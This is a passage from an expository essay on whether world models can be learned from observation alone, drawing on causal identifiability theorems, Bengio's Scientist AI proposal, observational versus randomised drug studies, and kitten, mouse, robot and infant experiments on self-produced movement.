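That comparison makes the goal-directed data look worse than they were. Reading the arm's position from the representation requires predicting position from representation, not the reverse. On that test, the best goal-directed networks, trained on frames eight steps apart, scored 0.80 for the shoulder and 0.78 for the wrist. With consecutive frames, the wrist score was about zero because the arm barely moved between them, which left the network little change to learn from. The test images also followed the same Gaussian distribution as the random-walk data, which probably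 favoured the networks trained on those data.

The experiment also does not show that purposeful movement itself was the problem. The program tended to keep the wrist near one of two extreme positions, the two joints moved at different rates, and the shoulder sometimes turned so far that different angles produced the same image. Each of these breaks an assumption of the theorem, and the experiment did not isolate their effects.

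Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting training data through exploration that resembles a random walk in all directions. Movement therefore keeps some of its importance, because although the learner can just observe, somebody has to move the arm in many different ways. Recordings of skilled people at work may not contain that variety.

### What the theorem leaves unproved about actions

A learner that recovers the arm's position from images has not learned how motor commands move the arm. The theorem covers hidden variables that change according to the equation above, which contains no actions. Klindt and colleagues say that the effect of each action on the hidden state "must still be learned". They prove that a plan made with the recovered variables is as good as one made with the true ones, if the cost of a state does not change when the variables are rotated, but the proof assumes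 the effects of actions are known. In the accompanying test, they drew a straight line between two positions in the representation and retrieved the stored images closest to it, without choosing any motor commands.

Two other theoretical papers include actions. Zhang and colleagues study a similar training method in a world where actions have linear effects. They prove that it can recover both the hidden state and the average effect of every action if, among other conditions, the recorded actions vary even when the state is the same. Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, also require each learned number to correspond to a single hidden variable instead of a rotated mixture. With d hidden variables, their proof requires 2d + 1 actions that change the variables' behaviour in sufficiently different ways, so an arm with two joint angles would need five. Both proofs would hold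 for a learner that only received a record of someone else's actions.

### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues propose building "Scientist AI", a capable observer that would model the world without pursuing goals in it. They fear that people could lose control of highly capable systems that act on goals, and they think a system that only explains and predicts could provide many of the same benefits at less risk.

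Scientist AI would consist of a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. The system would not commit itself to a single theory. It would weigh them by Bayes' rule,

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × P(theory)

so that a theory gains weight if it was plausible to begin with and if it makes the data likely. Suppose that one theory, with a weight of 70%, gives a patient a 90% chance of recovering on a certain drug, while a rival with a weight of 30% gives a 20% chance. The system would answer 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, or 69%, and could report that its theories disagree.

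Bengio and colleagues would keep the system from acquiring goals by fixing its training objective independently of its interactions with the real world, so that it could not improve its score by changing events. They would also ask it only counterfactual questions, such as what would happen if nobody saw its answer, which limits the danger of a prediction changing the outcome it predicts.

Under the proposal, the system gets causal knowledge from data and prior assumptions, without acting. The proposal need not claim that observation settles every causal question. In the drug example, patients who took the drug may have recovered more often because it works, or because doctors gave it to healthier patients. If both theories make the existing records equally likely, Bayes' rule does not change the ratio of their weights, and neither will more records of the same kind.

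The main objection to learning without acting is that the learner may never be able to reduce its uncertainty, even if it represents that uncertainty accurately. Defenders can reply that someone else can do the experiments. Scientist AI could calculate which experiment would best distinguish between its theories, and researchers could decide whether to run it and add the result to the data. Reading the results of a randomised trial can teach as much about a drug as conducting the trial. Scientist AI is still only a plan, so nobody knows how good its theories or suggested experiments would be.

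Making this reply means giving up part of the claim that observation is enough. Once people run the trials the system suggests, its later data depend on its earlier answers, so it no longer learns by observation alone, even if it has no goals and never touches the equipment. A system that did not influence the trials would still learn by observation alone, but it might wait as long as the astronomers did for the result that decides between its theories.

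## The view that it depends on what the data can determine

On the third view, observation alone is enough to learn the parts of a world model that the observed data can determine. Learning the other parts requires a different kind of data or a further assumption, and acting helps only if it provides such data.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Association concerns what seeing one thing reveals about another, written P(y | x). Intervention concerns what happens if someone sets a variable, written P(y | do(x)). Counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, given what did happen. Predicting the next video frame is a question of association, while choosing an action requires knowledge of interventions.

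*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines all three levels with a structural causal model. Such a model has background variables, whose values come from outside the model with certain probabilities, and a rule for calculating every other variable. An intervention on a variable replaces its rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules unchanged.

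In one of their examples, someone rolls two dice and reports only the sum and the difference. A sum of 2 means both dice show 1, so the difference must be 0. But if the person reports a sum of 2 whatever the dice show, the difference is 0 with its usual probability of 1/6.

In another example, a drug's association with survival is the opposite of its effect on survival. Of 1,000 hypothetical patients, 250 have a natural resistance to the disease. Every resistant patient who takes the drug survives, and every other patient who takes it dies. Without the drug, 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors cannot tell who is resistant, but 95% of resistant patients have high blood pressure and none of the others do. The doctors give the drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and 10% of those without.

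On average, 290 patients get the drug. Of these, 215 are resistant, so 74% of the treated patients survive. Only 35 of the 710 untreated patients are resistant, and 32% of the untreated survive. The drug therefore looks helpful. But if a health official gave it to everyone, only the 250 resistant patients would survive, whereas 400 would survive if nobody took it.

A counterfactual question is whether the drug would have saved the 483 of these patients who went without it and died. It would have saved only the resistant ones, about 2%. No experiment can check this directly, because the same patients can't be treated again. In other cases, even a perfect trial cannot settle the counterfactuals. If half of all patients survive with a drug and half survive without it, the drug may do nothing, or it may save one half and kill the other. In the short note *3 layer causal hierarchy*, Pearl writes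 that computing counterfactuals requires the model's equations or some of their properties.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one level almost never determine everything at the levels above. "Almost never" means that if a structural causal model were picked at random, the probability would be zero that its observational data determined the results of all interventions. More data of the same kind or a faster computer would not help. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright used the slogan "no causes in, no causes out" for this idea in 1989.

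Two of the same researchers, Ibeling and Icard, reached a similar result using topology. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) shows that causal inference without substantive assumptions is possible only in a negligibly small set of models. It adds that observational data cannot verify the assumptions that would make causal inference valid. However, data can sometimes refute an assumption, and some tests for hidden causes rely on this.

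The causal hierarchy theorem implies that observations leave some questions about interventions open, but they may still answer others. The theorem also concerns a learner that assumes nothing about causes, and few learners are in that position. Someone who knows that a lamp came on after a switch moved, for example, knows that the lamp did not move the switch. Bareinboim and colleagues spend much of their paper on how people can use partial knowledge of this kind, drawn as a graph of which variables may influence which, to work out the results of interventions from observations.

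### Two worlds with identical recordings

*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) gives a small example of the problem. To make it concrete, suppose a demonstrator tosses a fair coin out of the camera's view and presses a button only if it lands heads. Let U be the coin, A the button and Y a lamp, where 1 means heads, pressed or lit, and 0 means tails, not pressed or dark.

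In world 1, the button controls the lamp, so Y = A. In world 2, the button does nothing, and a hidden circuit lights the lamp whenever the coin lands heads, so Y = U. In both worlds, half the recordings show the button pressed and the lamp lit, and the other half show the button unpressed and the lamp unlit. A learner could watch a million recordings and predict the lamp perfectly from the button, but still not know which world it was in.

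If somebody presses the button regardless of the coin, the probability that the lamp lights, P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)), is 1 in world 1 and 1/2 in world 2.

A single press that leaves the lamp dark rules out world 1. A lit lamp is weaker evidence, because the lamp also lights after half of these presses in world 2, so each lit lamp doubles the odds in favour of world 1. If the two worlds were equally likely at first, a lit lamp after each of ten presses would bring the odds to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1 in favour of world 1.

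Anyone can press the button, as long as the coin does not influence whether they press it. A learner that pressed it only when the coin landed heads would learn no more than a spectator, even though it was acting.

The recordings do narrow the possibilities. In half of the runs, the demonstrator pressed the button and the lamp lit, so a forced press would have had the same result. In the other half, the recordings don't show what a press would have done. The probability that a forced press lights the lamp is therefore between 1/2 and 1, and the two worlds are at opposite ends of this range.

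Filming the coin as well would not show which world the demonstrator is in, because the worlds differ only when he presses on tails, and he never does. If he occasionally pressed on tails by mistake, that would be enough to tell them apart, because the lamp would light in world 1 and stay dark in world 2.

### When recordings reveal effects

A learner can determine the effect of an action from recordings if three conditions hold. Let H be everything the learner has on record when the actor chooses, and let Y(a) be the outcome that would follow action a.

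Consistency means that when the actor takes action a, the recorded outcome is Y(a). It can fail if one label covers different actions. For example, if a robot's log labels both gentle and hard pushes "push", then pushing has no single outcome.

Exchangeability means that, among cases with the same H, the actor's choice is independent of Y(a). This rules out a hidden common cause of the action and the outcome. The condition fails in World 2 because the coin determines both whether the demonstrator presses and whether the lamp lights.

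Positivity means that, for every H in question, each action under consideration has some chance of appearing in the data. Together the conditions give

P(Y(a) = y | H) = P(Y(a) = y | H, A = a) = P(Y = y | H, A = a)

The first equality follows from exchangeability and the second from consistency. Positivity ensures that there are cases from which to estimate the last term. The left side is the result of an intervention, P(Y = y | H, do(A = a)), and the right side contains only recorded quantities.

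Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, give equivalent conditions for models that take an action as input. They write that if the conditions fail, the model's output is "only a predictive conditional". So adding an action input is not enough for a model to learn what actions do.

The drug example meets all three conditions if the records include blood pressure, because the doctors decide whom to treat by blood pressure and chance. Among patients with high blood pressure, all of the treated and 70% of the untreated survive. Among the rest, just under 2% of the treated and 31% of the untreated survive. The first group makes up 23.75% of patients and the second 76.25%. Weighting the survival rates by these shares gives 25% survival if everyone took the drug and 40% if nobody did. The health official would get the same results by experiment. But if the doctors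 had also acted on something missing from the records, such as how ill a patient looked, the same calculation could give a wrong answer, and nothing in the records would reveal the error.

A learner can also use the records to improve on the doctors' decisions. Under the doctors' practice, 442 of the 1,000 patients survive. Giving the drug to everyone with high blood pressure and nobody else would raise this to 471. Yu proves more generally that a learner can outperform an imperfect demonstrator if it knows the effects of the available actions. It can get that knowledge from recordings if the three conditions hold.

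Confounding errors occur when exchangeability fails, and coverage errors occur when positivity fails. The prism's calibration error is also a failure of identification, but a neglect error can occur even when the data determine the detail that matters.

### Copying, predicting and choosing

Yu uses this framework to compare three ways of controlling a robot. A behaviour-cloning system learns which action the demonstrator would take given the history. A world-action model predicts a future, such as the next few seconds of video, and then infers the action that goes with it. A planner with an action-conditioned world model predicts what would follow each possible action and picks the one with the best result.

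A world-action model may seem to understand more than a copier, but Yu proves that they behave identically if both learn perfectly from the same recordings. With h for the history, y for a future and a for an action,

Σ p(y | h) p(a | h, y) = p(a | h)

where the sum runs over all possible futures. For example, suppose that recorded drivers brake for a dog 70% of the time and swerve the other 30%. The world-action model generates a future with a stopped car 70% of the time and infers that the driver braked, so it brakes as often as the copier does.

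The proof assumes that the model samples futures in proportion to their probability. A system that always picked the most likely future would always brake. Predicting the future may also help a real system learn from limited data, as Yu acknowledges. But better driving would not show that the system can correctly predict what would happen if it swerved.

Yu also shows that a predictor without the action as an input cannot reduce its error on questions about specified actions below a certain minimum. Suppose two actions lead with certainty to two different outcomes, and a test asks about each action equally often. Such a predictor can do no better than give each outcome a probability of 50%, which is an error of one bit per question. A model that receives the action can reduce this error to zero.

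A further theorem quantifies the loss caused by missing data. The demonstrator always takes action 0, which gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 1 in a good world and 0 in a bad one, but nobody ever takes it, so the recordings are the same in both. Regret is how far a choice falls short of the best available. If a learner takes action 1 with probability p, its expected regret is (1 − p)/2 in the good world and p/2 in the bad one. These add up to 1/2, so the larger is always at least 1/4, and it equals 1/4 when p = 1/2. A copier never takes action 1, so its regret in the good world is 1/2. A learner that tries action 1 once finds out which world it is in and has zero regret after that.

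The figure of 1/4 applies to the worse of two worlds that Yu constructed. One trial is enough only because the payoffs involve no chance, and a learner with noisy results would need more. Not knowing an effect can also be harmless. Someone who wants the lamp lit should press the button in world 1 and loses nothing by pressing it in world 2, so they don't need to know which world they are in. The theorem also doesn't require the learner to run the trial itself, because Yu defines an interventional learner as one that receives the results of interventions.

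### How much variation is enough

Positivity requires only that each action has some chance of appearing in the data, but very rare actions may still be hard to learn about. Zhang and colleagues' proof requires recorded actions to vary even when the state is the same, and they calculate how the amount of variation matters.

In their model, the next state is on average Az + Ba, where z is the current state, a is the action, and A and B measure how much each contributes. For simplicity, suppose that all of these are single numbers and that the demonstrator always chooses a = z. If the next state averages 0.8z, then A = 0.5 and B = 0.3 fit the data, but A = 0.2 and B = 0.6 fit equally well. The two models make the same predictions as long as the demonstrator keeps choosing a = z, although the second gives the action twice the effect.

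Random variation in the actions makes it possible to tell the two models apart. Zhang and colleagues measure this variation with σ, which is 0 when the state completely determines the action and 1 when the action is independent of the state. For any σ above 0, perfect training recovers the effects of actions. With imperfect training, a model with a small error on the recorded behaviour can have an error 1/σ² times as large on actions that vary freely around the same average. The factor is 25 when σ is 0.2 and 100 when σ is 0.1. This is the worst case, and the error may usually be smaller.

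To test the theory, they trained networks on 100,000 transitions from a simulated two-dimensional world, at six values of σ from 0 to 1. At σ = 0, the networks predicted the recorded behaviour accurately but made large errors on other actions. A planner used each network to choose among 210 six-step action sequences. When σ was low, the sequence it chose could end far from where the network had predicted. As σ rose, the planner's average distance from its goal fell sharply, reaching almost zero at the highest values.

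These results concern coverage and do not address hidden common causes. Zhang and colleagues assume that the observations reveal the whole state and that random disturbances to it are independent of the action. If an unrecorded factor influenced both the demonstrator's actions and their outcomes, the data could include a wide range of actions and still mislead the learner.

### What robust behaviour implies

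The results so far derive what a learner can know from its data. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) start instead from how well an agent performs. They prove that an agent that makes good decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment.

A guessing game illustrates the proof. A lamp is lit with probability P, and an agent wins a point if it correctly guesses whether the lamp is lit. An experimenter announces that he will switch the lamp on with probability q and otherwise leave it alone, so it will be lit with probability q + (1 − q)P. An agent that always guesses as well as possible changes its guess from dark to lit when this probability passes 1/2. If it changes at q = 0.375, then P must be 0.2. Richens and Everitt's algorithm applies the same idea to interventions on every relevant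 variable, and uses the agent's choices to calculate which variables influence which and how strongly.

This works even for imperfect agents. If an agent's regret is small, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the regret, and the algorithm may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model can find good decisions under such changes.

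The theorem covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as classifying an image or betting on a lamp. This excludes most of what a robot does. Kori and Russo cite a 2025 paper by Ceriscioli and Mohan that extends the result to decisions that do affect the environment. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what has changed, as when the experimenter announces q.

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and they give algorithms for extracting the model from the agent's choices. For example, one could ask the agent whether it would rather aim for a stiff door to open at most 30 times in 100 pushes or more than 30 times. Varying the threshold and noting where the agent's choice switches gives an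 estimate of how often it expects a push to work. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to partly observed and stochastic settings. "Contain" here means that an outsider can reconstruct the model from what the agent does, not that some part of the agent is recognisably a simulator.

Richens and Everitt's theorem and its successor do not show that a learner must act, because both take a capable agent as given and do not address how it acquired its model. The agent could have experimented, read about other people's experiments, learned from recordings that met the three conditions, or received the model from its designers.

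If robust decisions require a causal model, and observations alone almost never determine one, then an observer without causal assumptions has no guarantee of making robust decisions. Richens and Everitt make a similar point about classifiers. A classifier can learn exactly how often each feature occurs with each label, but these frequencies generally don't show which causes which, and without that information the classifier isn't guaranteed to adapt when either changes. It could still adapt well by luck if its built-in biases happened to suit the case.

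### How large the errors are in medicine

Researchers can measure such errors in medicine, where they have often estimated a treatment's effect from data on ordinary care and then run a randomised trial. The trial assigns the treatment at random, so no hidden variable can influence who gets it.

Hormone replacement therapy is a well-known case of disagreement. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* reports that a 1998 meta-analysis of observational studies found that women taking oestrogen and progestin together had 0.66 times the risk of coronary heart disease of women taking neither, and women taking oestrogen alone had 0.70 times the risk. *Cardiovascular Disease in Women and the Role of Hormone Replacement Therapy* reports that findings like these helped support over 90 million hormone prescriptions a year.

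The Women's Health Initiative, which began in 1993, then randomly assigned more than 16,000 women to the combined treatment or a placebo. Neither the women nor their doctors knew who was taking which. The researchers stopped this part of the trial in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, because the harms outweighed the benefits. The observational studies had suggested that hormones reduced heart disease by about a third, but in the trial, women on hormones had 1.29 times the rate of coronary heart disease (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.63) and 1.41 times the rate of stroke of women on the placebo. A separate comparison of oestrogen alone with placebo found no significant increase in heart disease.

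One explanation is a hidden common cause. *Coronary Artery Disease in Women* points out that women who took hormones tended to be wealthier and healthier, to exercise more and to seek medical care, so they might have had less heart disease even without them. Another common explanation, given in *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology*, is that the studies compared time on hormones with time off them, instead of following women from the day they started, as a trial would. This can miss early harm, because many of the women counted as users have already come through the first years of treatment. An earlier trial in women who already had heart disease fits this explanation, since coronary events in the hormone group rose during the first two years and fell in the third and fourth.

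Some of the disagreement may arise because the observational studies were partly right about a different group of women. Most women in the Women's Health Initiative started treatment long after menopause, and *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* notes that later analyses suggested a different balance of risks for women who start earlier.

Most errors are smaller than this, but errors this large are not rare. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* analysed 29 reviews that compared observational studies of drugs with randomised trials. The median ratio between the two estimates was 0.92, so on average they nearly agreed. But 43.2% of the comparisons showed differences that the paper classed as extreme, and in 17.6% the estimates differed significantly and pointed in opposite directions. Someone with only one observational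 study therefore can't rely on the close average agreement.

The lack of randomisation does not explain all of this disagreement. The same analysis cites a comparison of randomised trials that took their outcomes from routine medical records with randomised trials that collected their own. The ratio there was 0.80, further from agreement than the observational studies' 0.92.

The RCT-DUPLICATE project tested what researchers can learn from observational data when they copy a trial's design closely. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results* describes how the team used three American databases of insurance claims to imitate 32 drug trials. They applied each trial's entry criteria, treatments and outcomes to the patients in the databases, and pooled the results where they could use more than one database.

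In the project's main report, published in 2023, Wang and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.82 between the database results and the trial results. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the team could imitate closely and 0.53 for the other 16. The researchers made this split only after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison. A high correlation also does not rule out a bias that shifts all the estimates in the same direction.

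The 32 trials were also favourable cases, because the team chose trials whose main features the databases recorded. The wider literature is similarly narrow, since 93% of the 106 pairs of imitations and trials in the systematic review *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* concerned drugs. Drug studies come closer to meeting the three conditions than many other recordings do, because a prescription is a clearly defined action that insurers record, and doctors often treat similar patients differently.

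## Do animals and infants need self-produced movement to learn to see?

Young animals offer a more direct test of the three views than a doctor who learns from medical records, who has been able to see since infancy. A very young animal may still have to connect what it sees with what its body can do, and experimenters can control both what it sees and whether it moves itself.

Suppose two kittens see the same things, but one walks and the other rides. If a learner must act, only the walker should learn to use its eyes properly. If observation can be enough, the rider should learn just as much, as long as it notices what it sees. If what a learner can learn depends on what its data can determine, the rider should learn about its surroundings, such as which of two surfaces is further away, but not how walking changes the view, because it has never seen the view change as it walked.

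### The kitten carousel

Richard Held and Alan Hein published this experiment in 1963. They used ten pairs of kittens and raised eight pairs in darkness until the kittens were 8 to 12 weeks old. The other two pairs had already spent some hours a day in the light, but in holders that kept them from walking.

The apparatus was an arm that pivoted on a central post, inside a cylinder with striped walls. The active kitten wore a harness at one end of the arm and could walk round the post and turn. The passive kitten sat in a small gondola at the other end, and a linkage passed the active kitten's movements on to the gondola. Both kittens could move their heads, and the passive one could move its legs without moving the gondola. The walls looked much the same all the way round, so they both saw nearly the same thing.

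Each pair spent three hours a day in the carousel and otherwise lived in the dark. Held and Hein gave a pair the full set of tests once the active kitten began to stretch out its paws when lowered towards a table. This took most pairs about 30 hours in the carousel, with a range of 9 to 63 hours. Bermejo and colleagues give the exposure as eight weeks, which would have been 168 hours, but eight weeks was the age at which the youngest pairs started.

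The active kittens stretched out their paws towards a surface and blinked at an approaching object, but the passive kittens did neither. The two groups also differed on the visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a patterned surface just beneath one half and far below the other. A kitten starts on a board across the middle and steps down on one side. Every active kitten chose the shallow side on all twelve of its descents, while the passive kittens chose it about half the time, as expected by chance.

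Held and Hein then let the passive kittens move freely in a lit room for 48 hours. Afterwards, the kittens stretched out their paws normally and always chose the shallow side of the cliff, so the carousel had done no lasting damage. This does not show that walking caused the recovery, because two days in the room also gave the kittens more light, and far more to look at, than most of them had had in the carousel.

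### One eye for walking, one for riding

The passive kittens might have failed because riding had frightened them or taught them to keep still. Hein, Held and Gower tested this in 1970. As Bermejo and colleagues describe it, each kitten walked with one eye open and rode with the other open. When the kittens later used the eye that had been open while they walked, they stretched out their paws correctly and avoided the deep side of the cliff. When they used the other eye, they failed both tests. Fear or a general reluctance to move would have affected them whichever eye they used.

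This design does not rule out a difference in attention. If a kitten watches its surroundings more closely when it is walking, the eye it uses while walking gets better visual experience as well as experience linked to movement.

In another of the 1970 experiments, kittens rode first and were then allowed to walk. They needed more hours to learn to stretch out their paws than kittens that had walked from the start. Riding first therefore slowed their later learning.

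Other experiments show how specific the learning is. *NMDA receptors in visual cortex are necessary for normal visuomotor integration* describes a 1967 study in which Hein and Held fitted kittens with collars that hid their paws except when the kittens extended them while standing. These kittens stretched out their paws normally as a surface approached, but could not guide a paw accurately to a target. In 1970, Hein and his colleagues found that a kitten could reach accurately with an eye that had seen its limbs but not with the other eye. Kittens that lacked some general ability to see would probably not fail at one movement and succeed at a closely related one.

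### Giving a passive kitten something to watch

The psychologist Richard Walk suspected that passive kittens learned less because they paid less attention. He and his colleagues kept kittens from walking but gave some of them a reason to look around. One group watched toy cars race round a track, and another rode in a go-cart that moved when the kitten lifted its head and closed a switch. According to Bermejo and colleagues, the kittens that paid more attention could later tell the shallow side of the visual cliff from the deep side, while kittens that had seen as much light but had nothing special to attend to could not. Walk concluded that activity mainly directs attention, and that "the motor activity itself seems to contribute little".

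The go-cart kittens are weak evidence for this conclusion because they controlled their own travel, even without using their legs. The toy-car kittens are stronger evidence because they neither walked nor controlled the cars, yet they later chose the correct side of the cliff.

Froese and Ortiz-Garin reply that the kittens watching the cars could still move their heads and eyes and learn how those movements changed what they saw. Some self-produced movement could therefore still be necessary. But Held and Hein's passive kittens could also move their heads, and they failed. Head and eye movements were therefore not enough without something to hold the kittens' attention, and Walk's results suggest that kittens did not need to walk when something did hold it.

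Bermejo and colleagues note that other researchers had trouble replicating the carousel experiment. The safest interpretation is that riding in a dull environment does leave kittens with a deficit, and that inattention probably accounts for part of it.

### Could the passive kittens see?

A kitten may step onto the deep side because it doesn't see the drop, or because it sees the drop but doesn't know that it can't safely step there. Froese and Ortiz-Garin cite the second explanation as a reason not to draw conclusions about what the kittens experienced. Some of Held and Hein's observations fit this explanation. The passive kittens' pupils reacted to light, and their eyes could follow a moving hand.

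More recent work shows that different visual abilities can appear at very different times. In *Documentation of the Development of Various Visuomotor Responses in Typically Reared Kittens*, MacNeill, Myatt and colleagues (2021) raised kittens in total darkness for their first six weeks. Within a day of coming into the light, the kittens turned their heads to follow a swinging ball, and some struck at it. But on a stand where they had to jump to one of two platforms, they behaved as if they were blind for the first day or two. They took an average of 5.5 days to tell vertical stripes from horizontal ones. After a month, they could see only about a quarter as much fine detail as normal kittens of the same age, and they needed about three months to catch up.

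A kitten can therefore pass one visual test and fail another on the same day, so the cliff, paw and blink tests may measure more than one visual ability. The quick head-turning also suggests that at least one link between sight and movement needs very little visual practice. MacNeill and colleagues infer that following a target and seeing detail depend on different groups of neurons.

The collar experiments and the kittens' easy recovery favour the idea that riding mostly impaired the link between sight and particular movements. The toy-car result is harder to explain this way, because those kittens had no more practice at walking in the light than other passive kittens. Perhaps they saw depth better, and stepping away from a drop needs little practice once an animal sees it clearly.

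### Mice that could not control what they saw

*Visuomotor Coupling Shapes a Sensorimotor Circuit in Mouse Cortex* (Attinger, 2018) describes a modern version of the carousel experiment that also examined the brain. Attinger ran it with Bo Wang and Georg Keller, and they first published it in 2017. They raised mice in darkness, apart from six two-hour sessions in virtual reality. In each session, two mice ran on separate balls with their heads held still and saw the walls of a virtual corridor moving past. The coupled mouse's running controlled how fast the walls moved on both screens. The uncoupled mouse could run whenever it liked, but its running did not affect what it saw.

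The researchers then let every mouse control its own corridor and recorded neurons in the primary visual cortex. At random moments they stopped the walls for one second. If the mouse was running, the stop created a mismatch between the movement it should have seen and the movement it saw. Later they replayed the same scenes, including the stops, and examined the stops that occurred while the mouse was standing still. A neuron that responds only to what is on the screen should respond equally to both kinds of stop.

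In coupled mice, 865 of 2,259 visual cortex neurons (38%) responded to a mismatch, compared with 425 of 2,104 (20%) in uncoupled mice. More importantly, the neurons of coupled mice responded strongly, on average, when the walls stopped while the mouse was running, but hardly at all to the same stop during replay. Those of uncoupled mice responded about equally to both, so whether the mouse was running made little difference to their response.

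Both groups responded similarly when the mouse began to run and when the walls began to move. So signals about running and vision were reaching the cortex in the uncoupled mice, but the cortex was not combining them in the usual way. Attinger suggests that in a normal mouse, running excites certain neurons and visual movement inhibits them. When running and visual movement match, the excitation and inhibition cancel out. If the walls stop while the mouse is still running, the inhibition ends and the neurons fire. This resembles the comparison that von Holst and Mittelstaedt proposed in 1950. A simple model of this kind explained only 6% of the variation in the neurons' activity, but that was at least twice as much as a model using running or vision alone.

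The deficit was reversible, as it was in kittens. Attinger reports that normal experience of running and seeing restored the link.

The experiment shows that feedback that depends on a mouse's actions shapes its visual cortex, but not that the mouse must choose its own movements. Froese and Ortiz-Garin point out that the uncoupled mice lacked control over what they saw and also experienced no regular relation between running and seeing. The walls might stay still when an uncoupled mouse ran and rush past when it stood still, which was good evidence that no such relation existed. A mouse that learned to ignore its running when predicting what it would see had an accurate model of the only lit environment it had known, and that model became wrong only when the experimenters changed the environment.

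The same may be true of the kittens in the gondola, which could move their legs and see that this had no effect. That would explain why riding slowed their later learning, since they would have had to unlearn something that kittens straight from the dark did not. Both the carousel and the mouse experiment tested learners whose actions had never worked, which is different from testing learners that had never tried to act.

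### A robot carousel

Suzuki, Floreano and Di Paolo, in *The Contribution of Active Body Movement to Visual Development in Evolutionary Robots*, simulated a version of the carousel in which the learning process is completely known. Their wheeled robot had a camera that reduced each image to a grid of 25 grey values. A genetic algorithm, which copies and randomly alters the best controllers over many generations, produced a controller that could steer the robot around an enclosure without hitting the walls. The connections from the camera to the next layer of the network started at random values instead of being inherited, and each robot adjusted them as it drove, so that they came to respond to the most common patterns in the images.

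In the active condition, a robot drove itself while its visual connections developed. In the passive condition, its wheels turned at fixed speeds, so it spun on the spot or drove in small circles, though it could still turn its camera. After 400 steps, equivalent to two minutes, the researchers froze the connections and let every robot drive freely. The robots that had driven themselves during development performed significantly better.

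This is because the learning rule used only the images, not the wheel commands, so movement could affect learning only by changing what the camera saw. The passive robots saw different images from the active robot, because a robot spinning on the spot does not get the same views as a robot driving past a wall. A passive robot that started with the same random connections as the active robot and saw exactly the same images would have ended up with the same visual connections.

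Suzuki and colleagues claim only that movement matters because it determines what a learner sees. They regard the stronger claim, that a learner must also register its own movement, as untested in their robot. Their experiment therefore supports the view that movement matters for the information it provides, even though the robots that moved themselves did better. It also shows the importance of giving a yoked learner the same data as the active one. Disabling three of the five units in the next layer improved the passive robots' driving, which suggests that those units had learned patterns that interfered with driving.

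### Infants and the visual cliff

Most human infants can see depth before they can crawl. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* (Anderson, Campos and colleagues, 2013) describes a study by Walters of six-month-olds who could not yet move around by themselves. The infants stretched out their arms to meet the surface when Walters lowered them towards the shallow side of a visual cliff, but not when she lowered them towards the deep side. They could evidently tell the two sides apart, but they showed no sign of alarm when they landed on the deep side.

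Mothers report that new crawlers will plunge off a bed if nobody stops them, but that they begin to avoid drops two to four weeks after they start to crawl. This new wariness of heights has little to do with how often an infant has fallen. Bermejo and colleagues cite work by Karen Adolph showing that an infant who has learned to avoid a risky drop while crawling has to learn again after starting to walk. The infant has to relearn what its body can manage, since its eyesight does not get worse when it starts walking.

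Anderson and colleagues explain the wariness by visual proprioception, the sense of one's own movement that comes from seeing the scene flow past. Someone sitting in a stationary train feels this when the train alongside pulls out. As infants crawl, they come to rely on this flow at the edges of their vision to keep their balance. At a drop, the nearest visible surface is suddenly far away, so the flow almost disappears, and the infant feels unsteady.

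Crawlers are usually older and more developed than infants who cannot crawl, so comparing the two groups is not enough to show that crawling matters. Two experiments avoided this problem by randomly choosing which infants, none of whom could crawl, would practise driving a small motorised cart that moved forward when they pulled a joystick. The drivers swayed more than the other infants when experimenters moved the side walls of a small room around them. In the second experiment, the drivers' heart rates also rose more over the deep side of the cliff, relative to the shallow side, than the other infants' did. Drivers showed this sign of wariness only to the extent that they also responded to the moving walls.

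This is good evidence that travelling changes how infants use what they see, but weaker evidence that they must control the travelling, because the infants in the comparison group did not travel at all. Anderson and colleagues explain the benefit of crawling largely by the regularity it creates. A crawling infant looks where it is going, so forward movement always produces the same pattern of flow. An infant in someone's arms may be facing any direction, or looking at nothing in particular. If this explanation is right, an infant who often rode facing forwards and watched the way ahead should learn some of the same things. A few infants do become wary before they can move around by themselves.

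Infants can also tell their own motion from an object's before they crawl. Many theorists since Helmholtz have argued that this takes a great deal of learning. Kellman, Gleitman and Spelke (1987) moved sixteen-week-olds in a chair while the infants looked at a partly hidden rod. The infants treated the rod's visible ends as parts of one object when the rod moved, but not when its image shifted only because the chair moved. They did not control the chair's movement, but they had already had four months to move their heads and eyes.

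### Moving without learning

Not every form of crawling seems to help, which suggests that self-produced movement is not sufficient. Anderson and colleagues report a study in which infants aged eight and a half months searched for a toy after an experimenter moved it from one hiding place to another. When the infants had to wait three seconds before searching, 76% of those with at least nine weeks' experience of crawling or using a wheeled walker looked in the right place, compared with 13% of those with no such experience. But infants who dragged themselves along on their bellies did no better than infants who could not crawl. The researchers suggested that belly-crawling takes so much effort that infants have little attention left for their surroundings.

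The infants in that study were not assigned to a way of moving, so the belly-crawlers may have differed in other ways. Still, the finding is consistent with Walk's view of attention. Moving independently may itself change what infants attend to. *Effects of Independent Locomotion on Attentional Behavior in Infants* (Muscalu, Pena-Shaff and colleagues, 2017) found that infants who drove a robotic device changed how long they looked at things.

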